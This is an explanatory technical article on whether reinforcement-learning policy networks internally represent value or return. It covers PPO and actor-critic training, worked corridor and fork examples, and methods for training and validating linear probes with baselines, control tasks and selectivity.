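# Probing Reinforcement-Learning Policy Networks for Value and Return

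## Policy networks, returns and value functions

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, the environment gives it a numerical reward, and training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. In many current systems, a neural network called the policy network chooses the actions. It takes in the agent's observations, such as the pixels of a video game, and outputs a probability for each available action, but it does not output an estimate of the reward the agent can expect to collect.

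Such an estimate might still exist inside the network, as an intermediate result in choosing an action. Researchers look for it by training small models, called probes, on the outputs of the network's hidden layers. The question arises in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Behaviour alone is a weak guide to an agent's goal. A delivery robot that aims to reach the customer and one that aims to reach the nearest front door will act alike on every route where the nearest door is the customer's. If a policy evaluates outcomes internally, its network might contain an objective that researchers could read and check. In a project for the research program SPAR, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues used probes to look for value in the networks of reinforcement-learning agents.

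### Reward, return and value

A task proceeds in time steps, and one run from start to finish is an episode. At step t the environment is in state s_t, the agent takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t, and the environment moves to its next state. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. The standard definitions assume that the agent sees the whole state, but often it sees only part of it. For example, a single video frame does not show how fast a ball is moving.

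Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward loses a factor of γ for every step of delay. The return from step t is the discounted sum of rewards from that step to the last step of the episode, T:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

The return is a fact about one episode. Chance in the environment or in the policy can make it come out differently the next time, so the theory works with averages. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of the field, gives the usual three. The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s when it follows its policy:

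$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, whatever its policy would have preferred, and follows the policy from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\right]$$

The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, so the advantages in any state average to zero under the same weights.

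A small example shows how these quantities differ. A corridor has a goal at one end and five cells lying 1 to 5 steps away from it. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and the discount is 0.9. The agent can step toward the goal or away from it, but in the farthest cell a step away hits the wall and leaves the agent in place. The best policy always steps toward the goal, and under that policy the values are as follows.

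| Steps to goal | V(s) | Q, step toward | Q, step away | Advantage of stepping away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 | −0.154 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.590 | −0.139 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.590 | −0.066 |

The state value falls by about a third from one end of the corridor to the other, but the best action is the same in every cell. A policy network could therefore play perfectly by always outputting "toward", while a network that outputs V(s) has to distinguish the five cells.

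The values also depend on the policy. If the agent picks its direction by flipping a fair coin at every step, the values of the same five cells drop to roughly 0.703, 0.450, 0.298, 0.212 and 0.174. A state's value is therefore always its value for a particular agent. Values depend on the discount too. Murphy shows, for a close relative of this corridor, that with a discount of 0 only the cell next to the goal has any value. With a discount of 1, every action in every cell has the same value, because an agent that steps the wrong way can always come back, so only a discount between 0 and 1 favours the shortest path.

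### Actor and critic

Some algorithms output value estimates directly, so no probe is needed to find them. In Q-learning, for example, the network estimates Q(s, a) for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly, and actor-critic methods also learn a value estimate to guide those adjustments. The actor outputs action probabilities and the critic learns to predict return; each can be a separate network or part of a shared one. After training, the actor can choose actions without the critic.

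The critic matters during training because a raw return is a poor verdict on an action. A return of 0.8 is good news in a bad state and bad news in a good one. Actor-critic methods therefore compare what happened with what the critic predicted, and the simplest comparison uses a single step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the coin-flipping agent stands three steps from the goal and its critic has learned the correct values. A step toward the goal gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.450 − 0.298, or about +0.107, and a step away gives about −0.107. Training then makes the step toward the goal more likely and the step away less likely, although neither earned any reward. Most implementations add up several δ terms with shrinking weights to get the estimate Â_t, a method called generalized advantage estimation.

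Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, the actor-critic algorithm behind many of the agents that researchers have probed. Its main idea is to limit how far one round of training can move the policy. Let ρ_t be the probability that the updated policy gives to the action the agent took, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Training maximises

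$$L^{\text{policy}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where "clip" means that any ratio outside the range counts as the nearest end of it, and ε is a small constant such as 0.2. If the coin-flipping agent stepped toward the goal and got a positive advantage, the objective improves as the probability of that step rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a ratio of 1.2, and then goes flat. Nothing is left to gain in this round from pushing further. The limit turned out to matter a good deal. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all.

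The critic has an objective of its own, a squared error between its prediction and a target computed from the rewards that followed:

$$L^{\text{value}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}}\right)^2\right]$$

The critic's loss trains it to predict the expected return, while the actor's loss gives the actor no such target. Value enters the actor's loss only through Â_t, which determines whether the update makes the chosen action more or less likely, and how strongly.

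How much the two sets of demands mix depends on the architecture. In one common design, the actor and the critic are two output layers, or heads, on top of a shared trunk of earlier layers. Training combines their losses into one objective, with a coefficient that weights the critic's loss against the actor's and often a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random. Every update that trains the critic therefore also changes layers the actor uses. The alternative is to use two separate networks, as Schulman and colleagues did for their robotics tasks.

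Sharing one network between the policy and the value function can help because features that help predict return may also help choose actions. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) describes three drawbacks: someone has to choose how to weight the two objectives, either objective can interfere with the other, and both must train on the same data the same number of times. The paper's algorithm, PPG, keeps two networks but gives the policy network an extra value head. It periodically trains that head to predict return, with a penalty that keeps the action probabilities close to their previous values. The extra head exists only to shape the policy network's features. A PPG actor has therefore been trained directly to predict return even though its critic is a separate network, which matters when interpreting probes of the actor.

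It is not settled whether shared or separate actor and critic networks perform better. Cobbe and colleagues reported that sharing features was critical on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games. On the same benchmark, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that PPO with separate networks beat a shared network with four times as many parameters. The choice also affects how to interpret probe results. Finding value in a shared trunk is unsurprising because the critic's loss trains the trunk to represent it. With separate networks under plain PPO, as Garcin and colleagues point out, the critic can influence the actor only through the advantage estimates, so value in the actor's layers would need some other explanation.

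### Present, decodable, used

A neural network computes in layers, and a hidden layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. The policy networks in the PPO robotics experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units each, so they produced 128 activations for each observation. Larger networks produce many thousands.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity, such as V(s), from the activations of a network whose weights stay frozen. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, then sums the results and adds a constant.

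When a probe succeeds, it is easy to confuse three different claims about the network: that its activations contain the probed information, that a simple probe can decode it, and that the network uses it to choose actions.

The weakest claim is that value is present in the activations, meaning that some function, however complicated, could recover it. If the agent sees the whole state, its raw input already contains the value in this sense, because value under a fixed policy depends only on the state. For example, the pixels of a chessboard contain the value of the position. Later layers can preserve or lose this information but cannot add to it. Finding that value is present in an early layer is therefore almost no evidence of what the network has learned in training.

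Decodability also requires that a simple function be enough to recover the value. Suppose we move the corridor's goal to the middle, with five cells on each side, and a network has one activation x equal to the agent's position relative to the goal, from −5 to +5. The value is 0.9 raised to the power |x| − 1, so x determines it exactly. Yet a linear probe on x learns nothing, because the values are the same on both sides and the best straight line through them is flat. A probe that could take the absolute value would do far better. A failed probe is therefore ambiguous. The information may be absent or the probe may be too weak to extract it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting neural networks, points out.

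A network causally uses information if changing that information inside the network changes the action in the way the information implies. To test this, a researcher edits the activations while the network is running and observes the output. This test could show very little in the first corridor, where every value goes with the same action. It needs a state where value should affect the action, such as a fork with one reward down each branch. Raising the internal value of the left branch there should make the agent go left.

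Experiments outside reinforcement learning show that one of these claims can hold without the other. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a probe's score need not reflect how much the information matters to the task. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies a transformer (the network design behind most language models) that infers how expert its conversation partner is. A probe could read the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but editing it there had no effect. The same edit recovered most of the effect in layers past the network's midpoint, where a probe could read little. The study covers one model and 28 base conversations, so the particular layers may differ in other networks.

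The mismatch between what probes recover and what a network uses can run in both directions within a single network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision transformers, a type of image-processing network, that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the activations representing the objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the replacement flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Interventions are also limited, because they show that some activations matter without showing what information those activations carry. A researcher who edits a policy network and sees the action change still has to show that the edit changed a representation of value and not something else.

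## Whether choosing actions requires representing value

Even an actor not trained to predict return could learn to estimate value in its layers if that helps it choose actions. Researchers have offered reasons both to expect this and to doubt it.

### The argument for an internal estimate

Dumas and colleagues started from the idea that a policy network "could probably require some internal representation of value" to output an action. Hänni, a member of that team, had earlier described a mechanism that would produce one. Search often means considering several plans, estimating the value of each and picking the highest. If a network works this way, the value of its current situation equals the highest value among its options. Hänni suggested looking inside a game-playing agent for quantities related in this way, but cautioned that some processes people reasonably call search work differently.

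The argument that choosing actions requires representing value has three premises. The first is that a network must compare the outcomes of its actions to choose well. The second is that comparing outcomes requires a score for each one. The third is that a set of scores that ranks outcomes correctly amounts to an estimate of value.

A network can play the corridor perfectly by always outputting "toward", so it does not have to compare outcomes when it acts. The comparison happened during training, when the agent tried both directions and the updates favoured the one that led to more reward, and the weights store the result. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of ways to group a task's states, the coarsest of which puts together all states that share a best action. In the corridor, every state falls into one such group, and perfect play needs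 no finer distinctions.

Some networks seem to compare outcomes while they run. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides from ICLR, describes a network trained by reinforcement learning in which researchers found plans, a model of how actions change the environment and "sort of a value function". Whether a given agent compares outcomes probably depends on how demanding its task is.

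### A fork with two rewards

The corridor has only one reward, so the agent never has to choose between rewards. Suppose instead that the agent stands at a fork, with a reward of 1 one step to the right and a reward of 3 four steps to the left. Taking either reward ends the episode, and the discount is again 0.9. Going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 3 × 0.9³, or about 2.19, so the agent should go left. If the larger reward is twelve steps away, going left is worth only 3 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.94, so the agent should go right.

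A network could compute the value of each branch and pick the larger, but it could also choose correctly without computing either value. If d is the distance to the reward on the left, going left is better whenever 3 × 0.9^(d−1) is greater than 1, which is true for every d up to 11. A network that measures d and goes left when it is 11 or less will always make the right choice. Training sets this threshold, which depends on the reward sizes and the discount. If the distance to the right-hand reward also varies, the network can subtract it from d and go left when the difference is below 10.43, which is ln 3 divided by ln(1/0.9).

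This shortcut fails once the sizes of the rewards vary. Suppose the agent can see how large the left reward is, and this time it is 2. Left is now the better branch only up to seven steps, and a network with a fixed threshold of 11 would go the wrong way at eight, nine, ten and eleven. To choose correctly for every combination, a network has to weigh size against distance. With R and d standing for the size and distance of each reward, the correct rule is to go left when

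$$\ln R_{\text{left}} - 0.105\, d_{\text{left}} > \ln R_{\text{right}} - 0.105\, d_{\text{right}}$$

Each side is the logarithm of that branch's value, minus a constant that is the same for both. With only two branches, the network could compute the difference directly without representing each side separately. With ten branches, the natural solution is to compute a score for each, and the argument for an internal estimate is most convincing in this case.

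How much an agent needs to evaluate therefore depends on how much the trade-offs vary during its training. In Pong, for example, every point counts the same, so an agent could play fairly well using rules close to a fixed threshold. An agent that encounters rewards of many sizes at many distances would benefit more from representing something like value.

### Relative and absolute value

A network that scores every branch may not need to represent V(s), because choosing an action requires only the differences between scores, and the training signal also concerns differences.

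The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the network's weights, θ, to increase the expected return. For one sampled action it is the gradient of log π(a|s), multiplied by the return that followed. Training usually subtracts a baseline b(s) from the return first, and the critic's V(s) is the usual choice. Any baseline that depends only on the state has no effect on the average update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the proof:

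$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\, b(s)\right] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_\theta(a|s)}\, b(s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so adding the same bonus to every action has no effect on the actor's average update. The critic could therefore overestimate the current state's value by 10 or by 1,000 without changing the direction in which the actor moves on average, though the actor's updates would become much noisier. Only the baseline cancels in this way. The term γV(s_{t+1}) in the one-step advantage estimate does not, because the action affects which state comes next.

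Training can also work without a value network. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) covers methods for training language models that generate several answers to the same prompt and use their average reward as the baseline. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Comparing each answer with the average of the other three gives +1 and −0.33, which is the same signal multiplied by 4/3. Any value information in a model trained this way developed without a value network.

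The output layer leaves the same freedom. A policy network usually ends in one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e^c, which cancels. At the fork, logits of 2.19 and 1 give a 77% chance of going left, and so do logits of 102.19 and 101. The constant can differ from state to state, so a network could add V(s) to all its logits, or subtract it, without changing its behaviour. Training on actions cannot favour one version over another, because when the loss pushes up the logit of a chosen action, it pushes the others down by the same total amount. The average logit may still drift, since all the logits depend on shared weights, but the loss does not push it in either direction. *Reinforcement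 Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial, notes that the policy gradient alone leaves Q(s, a) undetermined up to a constant that is the same for every action.

### What a policy reveals about value

The differences between action values can sometimes be worked out exactly from the action probabilities. This is possible under entropy regularization, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. Entropy measures the randomness, and a temperature τ sets how much the bonus is worth relative to reward. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, worked with a close variant that penalises departure from a reference policy. For an entropy bonus on every step, the best policy satisfies

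$$\log \pi(a|s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}, \qquad V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$$

The log-probability of an action is its advantage divided by the temperature. With a uniform reference policy over K actions, a constant, log K, is also subtracted from the right-hand side of the first equation. Q and V here include future entropy bonuses, so they differ somewhat from the ordinary values.

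If the temperature is 1 and neither branch at the fork offers any further choice, then V(s) = ln(e^2.19 + e^1), or about 2.45. The advantage is −0.27 for going left and −1.45 for going right. Both are negative because V(s) includes a bonus for leaving the choice open. The probabilities of going left and right are 0.77 and 0.23. An observer who knows these probabilities and the temperature can subtract the logarithms to find that left is better by 1.19. But if both branches were worth 10 more, V(s) would be 12.45 and the probabilities would be the same.

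Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that this limit applies to whole tasks. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v(s). There is exactly one reward function that makes this the best policy and v its value function:

$$r(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[v(s') \mid s, a\right]$$

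where s′ is the next state. A count of the unknowns shows why. The corridor has five cells and two actions, so ten numbers describe its rewards. The policy supplies only five, since the two probabilities in a cell sum to 1. The five numbers left over are the values of the five cells.

Without an entropy bonus, adding γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to every reward, for any function Υ of the state, does not change the best policy. Cao and colleagues credit this older result to a 1999 paper by Ng and others. If Υ is the corridor's own value function, each step toward the goal now pays 0, and each step away pays a penalty equal to its old advantage, such as −0.19 in the cell next to the goal. The value of every cell is then 0. A researcher who watched only the best agent's actions could not tell whether value in its corridor rises toward the goal or is flat.

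These results concern what can be inferred from behaviour, so they do not rule out a value estimate in the hidden layers. They do show that an actor never needs an estimate at a particular absolute level to produce its output. More can be inferred from behaviour in several settings. Cao and colleagues found that the optimal policies for the same reward under two different discounts, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine that reward up to a constant.

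Actual agents may reveal less than the formula allows. PPO usually adds its entropy bonus to the current step's loss rather than to the return, and training stops short of the optimum, so a PPO agent's log-probabilities match its advantages only roughly. A policy that always takes the best action reveals even less. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such a policy shows which action has the highest value, but not by how much.

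### When evaluating is harder than acting

Predicting value can also require information that is useless for choosing actions. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) compare two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. The opening scenes differ only in their colours, and the best action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and the reward for reaching the goal is 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the opening would be worth about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. To predict those values from the opening scene, a network has to memorise an incidental detail, such as that a black background goes with the short level. In an unseen level, the agent can still move right even though it cannot predict its return.

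Raileanu and Fergus built an agent on this reasoning. Its actor and critic had separate networks, and the actor also learned to predict advantages. A penalty discouraged the actor's features from revealing which of two observations came earlier in an episode, and so how much of the level remained. The agent set a new record on Procgen at the time. This is indirect evidence that an actor can do without value, because the penalty may not have removed all of that information. Raileanu and Fergus also argue that predicting value can help with training. In their view, the policy's own gradients are too sparse and noisy to teach good visual features, and predicting value supplies a steadier signal. Their actor got this signal from predicting advantages instead.

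A representation can contain enough information to determine the value but not the best action, or the reverse. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive a compressed description Z of their goal G. It calls Z action-sufficient if, given the state S and Z, the full goal adds no information about the best action A, or I(A; G | S, Z) = 0. Z is value-sufficient if the same condition holds with the value V in place of A. In the paper's number-line example, which is like the corridor with its goal in the middle, targets at equal distances to the left and right have the same value but require opposite moves. Distance is therefore value-sufficient but not action-sufficient, and direction is the reverse.

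Hyeon and colleagues tested this on a 4×4 grid where an agent carries two cubes to set positions, a task small enough to compute the best actions and values exactly. Across many goal descriptions, success depended much more on keeping action information than on keeping value information. A description that kept only the directions did well, and one that kept only the exact value did poorly. In simulated robot tasks from images, replacing goal descriptions learned by predicting value with ones learned by predicting actions raised success at moving a cube from 5% to 53%. These experiments tested ways to describe a goal to a network and did not use probes, but they show that good actions do not depend on an accurate value.

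Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, constructed tasks in which choosing good actions is much easier than computing value. In one of them, the state contains a logic circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed inputs. At each step the agent picks a gate to compute, and it earns a reward if the circuit's final output is 1. A neural network with a fixed number of layers and moderate width can choose the gates. To give the value at the start, a network has to work out the final output before the agent has computed any gates. Feng and Zhong proved that no network of that shape can do this for all circuits, assuming a separation between complexity classes (TC⁰ ≠ P) that most computer scientists believe. The agent can therefore choose every gate without estimating the final output. The proof concerns worst cases, though,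 and ordinary games may contain few situations like this.

There are also tasks where the policy is harder to represent than the action values. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs one in which two actions have equal value and an expert chooses between them by a complicated rule. The action values are simple, but copying the expert requires learning the rule. Without the tie, if the expert's choice were always strictly better, the action values would have to encode the rule too, because picking the action with the largest Q(s, a) would reproduce the expert's choices.

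### Why value may be decodable anyway

A probe may still find value in an actor, because the features that determine the best action often determine the return too. At the fork with rewards of 3 and 1, a network that uses the threshold still has to represent the distance d to the left reward, and d determines the value exactly. The value is 3 × 0.9^(d−1) when d is at most eleven steps, and 1 when d is larger, because the agent then turns right.

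Suppose d is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20. A linear probe given only d can predict V(s) with an R² of about 0.78, where R² is the share of the variation in value that the probe predicts. Even a probe given only whether the agent goes left or right reaches about 0.47, because the agent goes left exactly when something worth more than 1 is close enough. A probe would therefore score well even though the network chose without computing either branch's value.

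Other tasks have the same overlap. In Pong, the ball's position and direction determine where the paddle should go and who is likely to win the point. In a maze, the path to the exit gives both the next step and the number of steps left. A network that has learned such features for choosing actions has most of the information a probe needs to estimate value.

The fork can distinguish value from distance. Past eleven steps, the distance keeps growing while the value stays at 1, so an activation that tracks value should level off there, and one that tracks distance should keep changing.

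## How a value probe is trained and what its score can show

Researchers test whether a network's activations track value, distance or neither by fitting a probe and measuring how well it predicts. Every choice in this procedure affects what a good score means.

### From episodes to a score

The researcher lets the trained agent play many episodes and saves the activations of one hidden layer at each step t as a list of numbers, h_t. Each step also gets a label, the quantity the probe should predict. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000 from a separate set of levels.

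When the label is a number, such as value, the usual probe is a ridge regression. It predicts w·h_t + b, with the weights w and the constant b chosen to minimise

$$\sum_t \left(v_t - w \cdot h_t - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where v_t is the label. The penalty λ keeps the weights small. This matters in large layers, because a probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels exactly. When the label is a category, such as the direction in which the agent will next push a box, researchers use logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum per category and turns the sums into probabilities with a softmax. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network with one hidden layer.

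Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a random split of frames would put near-copies of the test examples into the training data. Splitting by episode avoids this, and splitting by level or task is stricter. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) probed robot-control networks trained to imitate demonstrated actions. On one benchmark, RobotWin, their probes reached an R² of 0.83 to 0.87 on new attempts at familiar tasks, but between −0.78 and −0.93 on unseen tasks. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the mean, so what these probes learned about success did not carry over to other tasks.

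### What the probe predicts

Observed return is the simplest target, because the saved episodes already contain it. A probe that predicts it on new episodes has found information about outcomes. But luck makes observed return noisy. For the coin-flipping agent in the corridor, if each of the five cells is equally common in the data, even a probe that gave the exact V(s) of every cell would have an R² of only 0.30, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible. If the simulator can restart from a saved state, the researcher can run the agent from that state many times and use the average return as the target. With 100 runs per state, the best possible R² in this example rises to 0.98.

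The critic's output has no such noise, and any actor-critic agent already provides it. But if the actor and critic share a trunk, a high probe score shows little, because the critic's loss has already trained the trunk to represent value. A probe trained on the critic's output also learns the critic's mistakes. Dumas and colleagues trained their supervised probes this way in Pong, where the critic mostly predicted an even game until the ball had passed the agent. A probe could match that critic perfectly and still be unable to tell who was about to win the point. Dumas and colleagues did not test their probes against actual returns.

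In small tasks a program can compute the exact value by starting at the last step, where the outcome is known, and working backwards. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, did this for tasks in which an agent steers a hidden state machine. At each step someone emits a symbol, the symbol moves the machine to a new state, and the agent earns 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. The agent picks the symbol with probability p, and otherwise chance picks it. With q for the machine's state, δ(q, a) for the state that follows when symbol a is emitted, and r for the number of steps left, the value is

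$$V(q, r) = p \max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-p)\, \mathbb{E}_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1)$$

Allchin used these values to grade the agents' rewards and probed for the state q instead. The same calculation could supply a probe target without the noise of observed returns or the errors of a critic.

Because the formula takes a maximum, it gives the value under the best possible play. The agent's own value is far lower if it plays like the coin-flipper. Replacing the maximum with an average weighted by the agent's action probabilities gives the agent's own value.

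### Whole layer, average or single position

Networks that process images or boards often keep a separate set of activations for each position. A probe can take as input the whole layer, the average over all positions, or one position at a time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tried all three on a Sokoban agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), with the critic's output as the target. Each layer had 64 activations for each of the board's 100 squares.

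| Input to the probe | Number of inputs | R², depending on the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 6,400 | 0.977 to 0.997 |
| Average over the squares | 64 | 0.952 to 0.995 |
| One square at a time | 64 | 0.410 to 0.792 |

Averaging discards all information about position on the board, yet it barely lowered the probes' scores. Taufeeque and colleagues think it likely that the probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent was about to step on, since other probes had shown that the network marks those squares. In Sokoban that count nearly determines the value, because every step gives a reward of −0.1 and delays the rewards that follow. At the agent's discount of 0.97, the final reward of 10 is worth about 5.6 if the level ends in 20 steps and about 3.0 if it ends in 40. The average can therefore predict value even if no part of the layer holds an estimate of it.

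Probing one position at a time suits quantities that have a separate answer for each square. Bush and colleagues predicted whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. A probe given one square's activations did almost as well as one given a 3×3 patch, which suggests that the network stores the answer at the matching position. These probes had 160 and 1,440 weights, too few to make memorisation likely.

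### A near-perfect score from distance alone

The corridor shows how a network with no value estimate can still produce an excellent score. Suppose its hidden layer stores only d, the number of steps to the goal. For the best policy's values, the best linear probe is

$$\hat{V} = 1.077 - 0.086\, d$$

The probe's error is below 0.01 in every cell, and its R² is 0.996. Over so few steps, the curve 0.9^(d−1) is almost a straight line, so a linear function of distance fits it closely. Nothing in the network represents the discount or the size of the reward. The probe supplies the numbers 1.077 and −0.086, which convert distance into value.

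A linear probe on the same activation also predicts the coin-flipping agent's values, with an R² of 0.90, although that agent's expected return is much lower. The score therefore cannot show which policy's value the network represents, or whether it represents a value at all. A probe can score well by using any quantity that correlates with value, as it probably did with the count of squares in Sokoban. Researchers use a set of comparisons to rule out such explanations.

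### Baselines

The most basic comparison is with a constant guess. R² includes it, because a probe that always predicts the mean scores 0. Accuracy does not: if 80% of examples belong to one category, a probe that always names that category is right 80% of the time. Allchin corrects for this by reporting recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority rate}}{1 - \text{majority rate}}$$

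With a majority rate of 80%, an accuracy of 90% gives a recovery of 0.5. Recovery is 0 for always guessing the majority class and 1 for a perfect probe, so it rescales accuracy much as R² rescales squared error.

Bush and colleagues had the same problem, since the agent never pushes a box off most squares. They used macro F1, which scores the probe on each category separately, counting both false alarms and misses, and then averages the scores. If 90% of squares were labeled "never" and the other four categories shared the rest, a probe that always predicted "never" would have 90% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.19.

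A probe on the raw observation checks whether the probe's target is already easy to read from the input. Suppose the corridor agent observes five numbers, one per cell, with a 1 for the cell it occupies and 0 elsewhere. A linear probe on the observation can use each cell's value as that cell's weight, which gives an R² of exactly 1 without any network. Bush and colleagues found that probes on their agent's activations did far better than probes on the board itself.

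Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, make the comparison part of a definition. They count an internal model as "learned" only if no equally simple function of the input produces it, and as "emergent" only if no simple function of the output does. Testing the second condition on a policy network requires a probe on its action probabilities. At the fork, the choice of left or right alone gave an R² of about 0.47, so value decoded from an actor's last layer may partly reflect the action it is about to choose.

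Researchers can test whether training contributed anything by fitting a probe to a network with random weights or to a random projection of the input. Random weights mix the input into many new features, and a linear probe can often find a useful combination of them. In the robot study, a probe on a random projection reached an R² of 0.39 on unseen tasks in the main benchmark, about 70% of the 0.55 reached with the best trained network.

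A value probe can also score well by reading elapsed time. If the corridor agent always starts five steps from the goal and walks straight there, a probe on a network that only counts steps gets the same R² of 0.996. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted probes to the fraction of the episode completed and to the identity of the task. These probes reached an R² of about 0.03 and 0, so neither variable alone could explain the result.

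Comparing matched pairs of frames holds factors such as task and time step fixed instead of measuring them separately. Zhang and colleagues paired frames from the same task and time step whose targets differed by at least 0.20, then counted how often the probe gave the higher prediction to the frame with the higher target. Random guessing would score 50% on this test, and probes on one robot network averaged about 92%.

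Pairs of states could also separate value from distance. Suppose the left reward at the fork is four steps away in both states, but is 3 in one and 2 in the other. The values are then 2.19 and 1.46, but the distances are equal. A network that stores only distance would give both states the same activations, and a probe would rank them no better than chance.

Using data from another policy guards against patterns that come from the agent's own behaviour. A skilled agent visits a narrow set of states, and in the corridor its direct walk makes elapsed time and distance perfectly correlated. Random play breaks that correlation. When Allchin repeated the state probes on random play, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for agents that had to keep a running count modulo 5. The returns observed during random play are those of the random policy, so to measure the original agent's value, the researcher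 has to let that agent take over from each state and record what it earns.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe can score well by memorising which label goes with which input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned a random part of speech to every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

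| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes score nearly the same on the real labels, but the large nonlinear probe could learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also helped to interpret the comparison with random weights. A linear probe reached 96.3% on a layer with random weights and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 on the random layer and 31.4 on ELMo's. The probe on the random layer therefore relied more on recognising individual words, so the similar accuracies don't show that training added almost nothing.

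In the corridor, the equivalent is to give each cell a random number that stays fixed across episodes. A linear probe on the five-number observation fits any such labels perfectly, so its selectivity is 0 even though it predicts value perfectly. A linear probe on distance alone reaches an average R² of 0.25 on random labels, which leaves a selectivity of about 0.75 for value, a high score for a network that stores only distance. Selectivity can show that a probe is not just memorising, but not whether it is reading value or something closely correlated with value.

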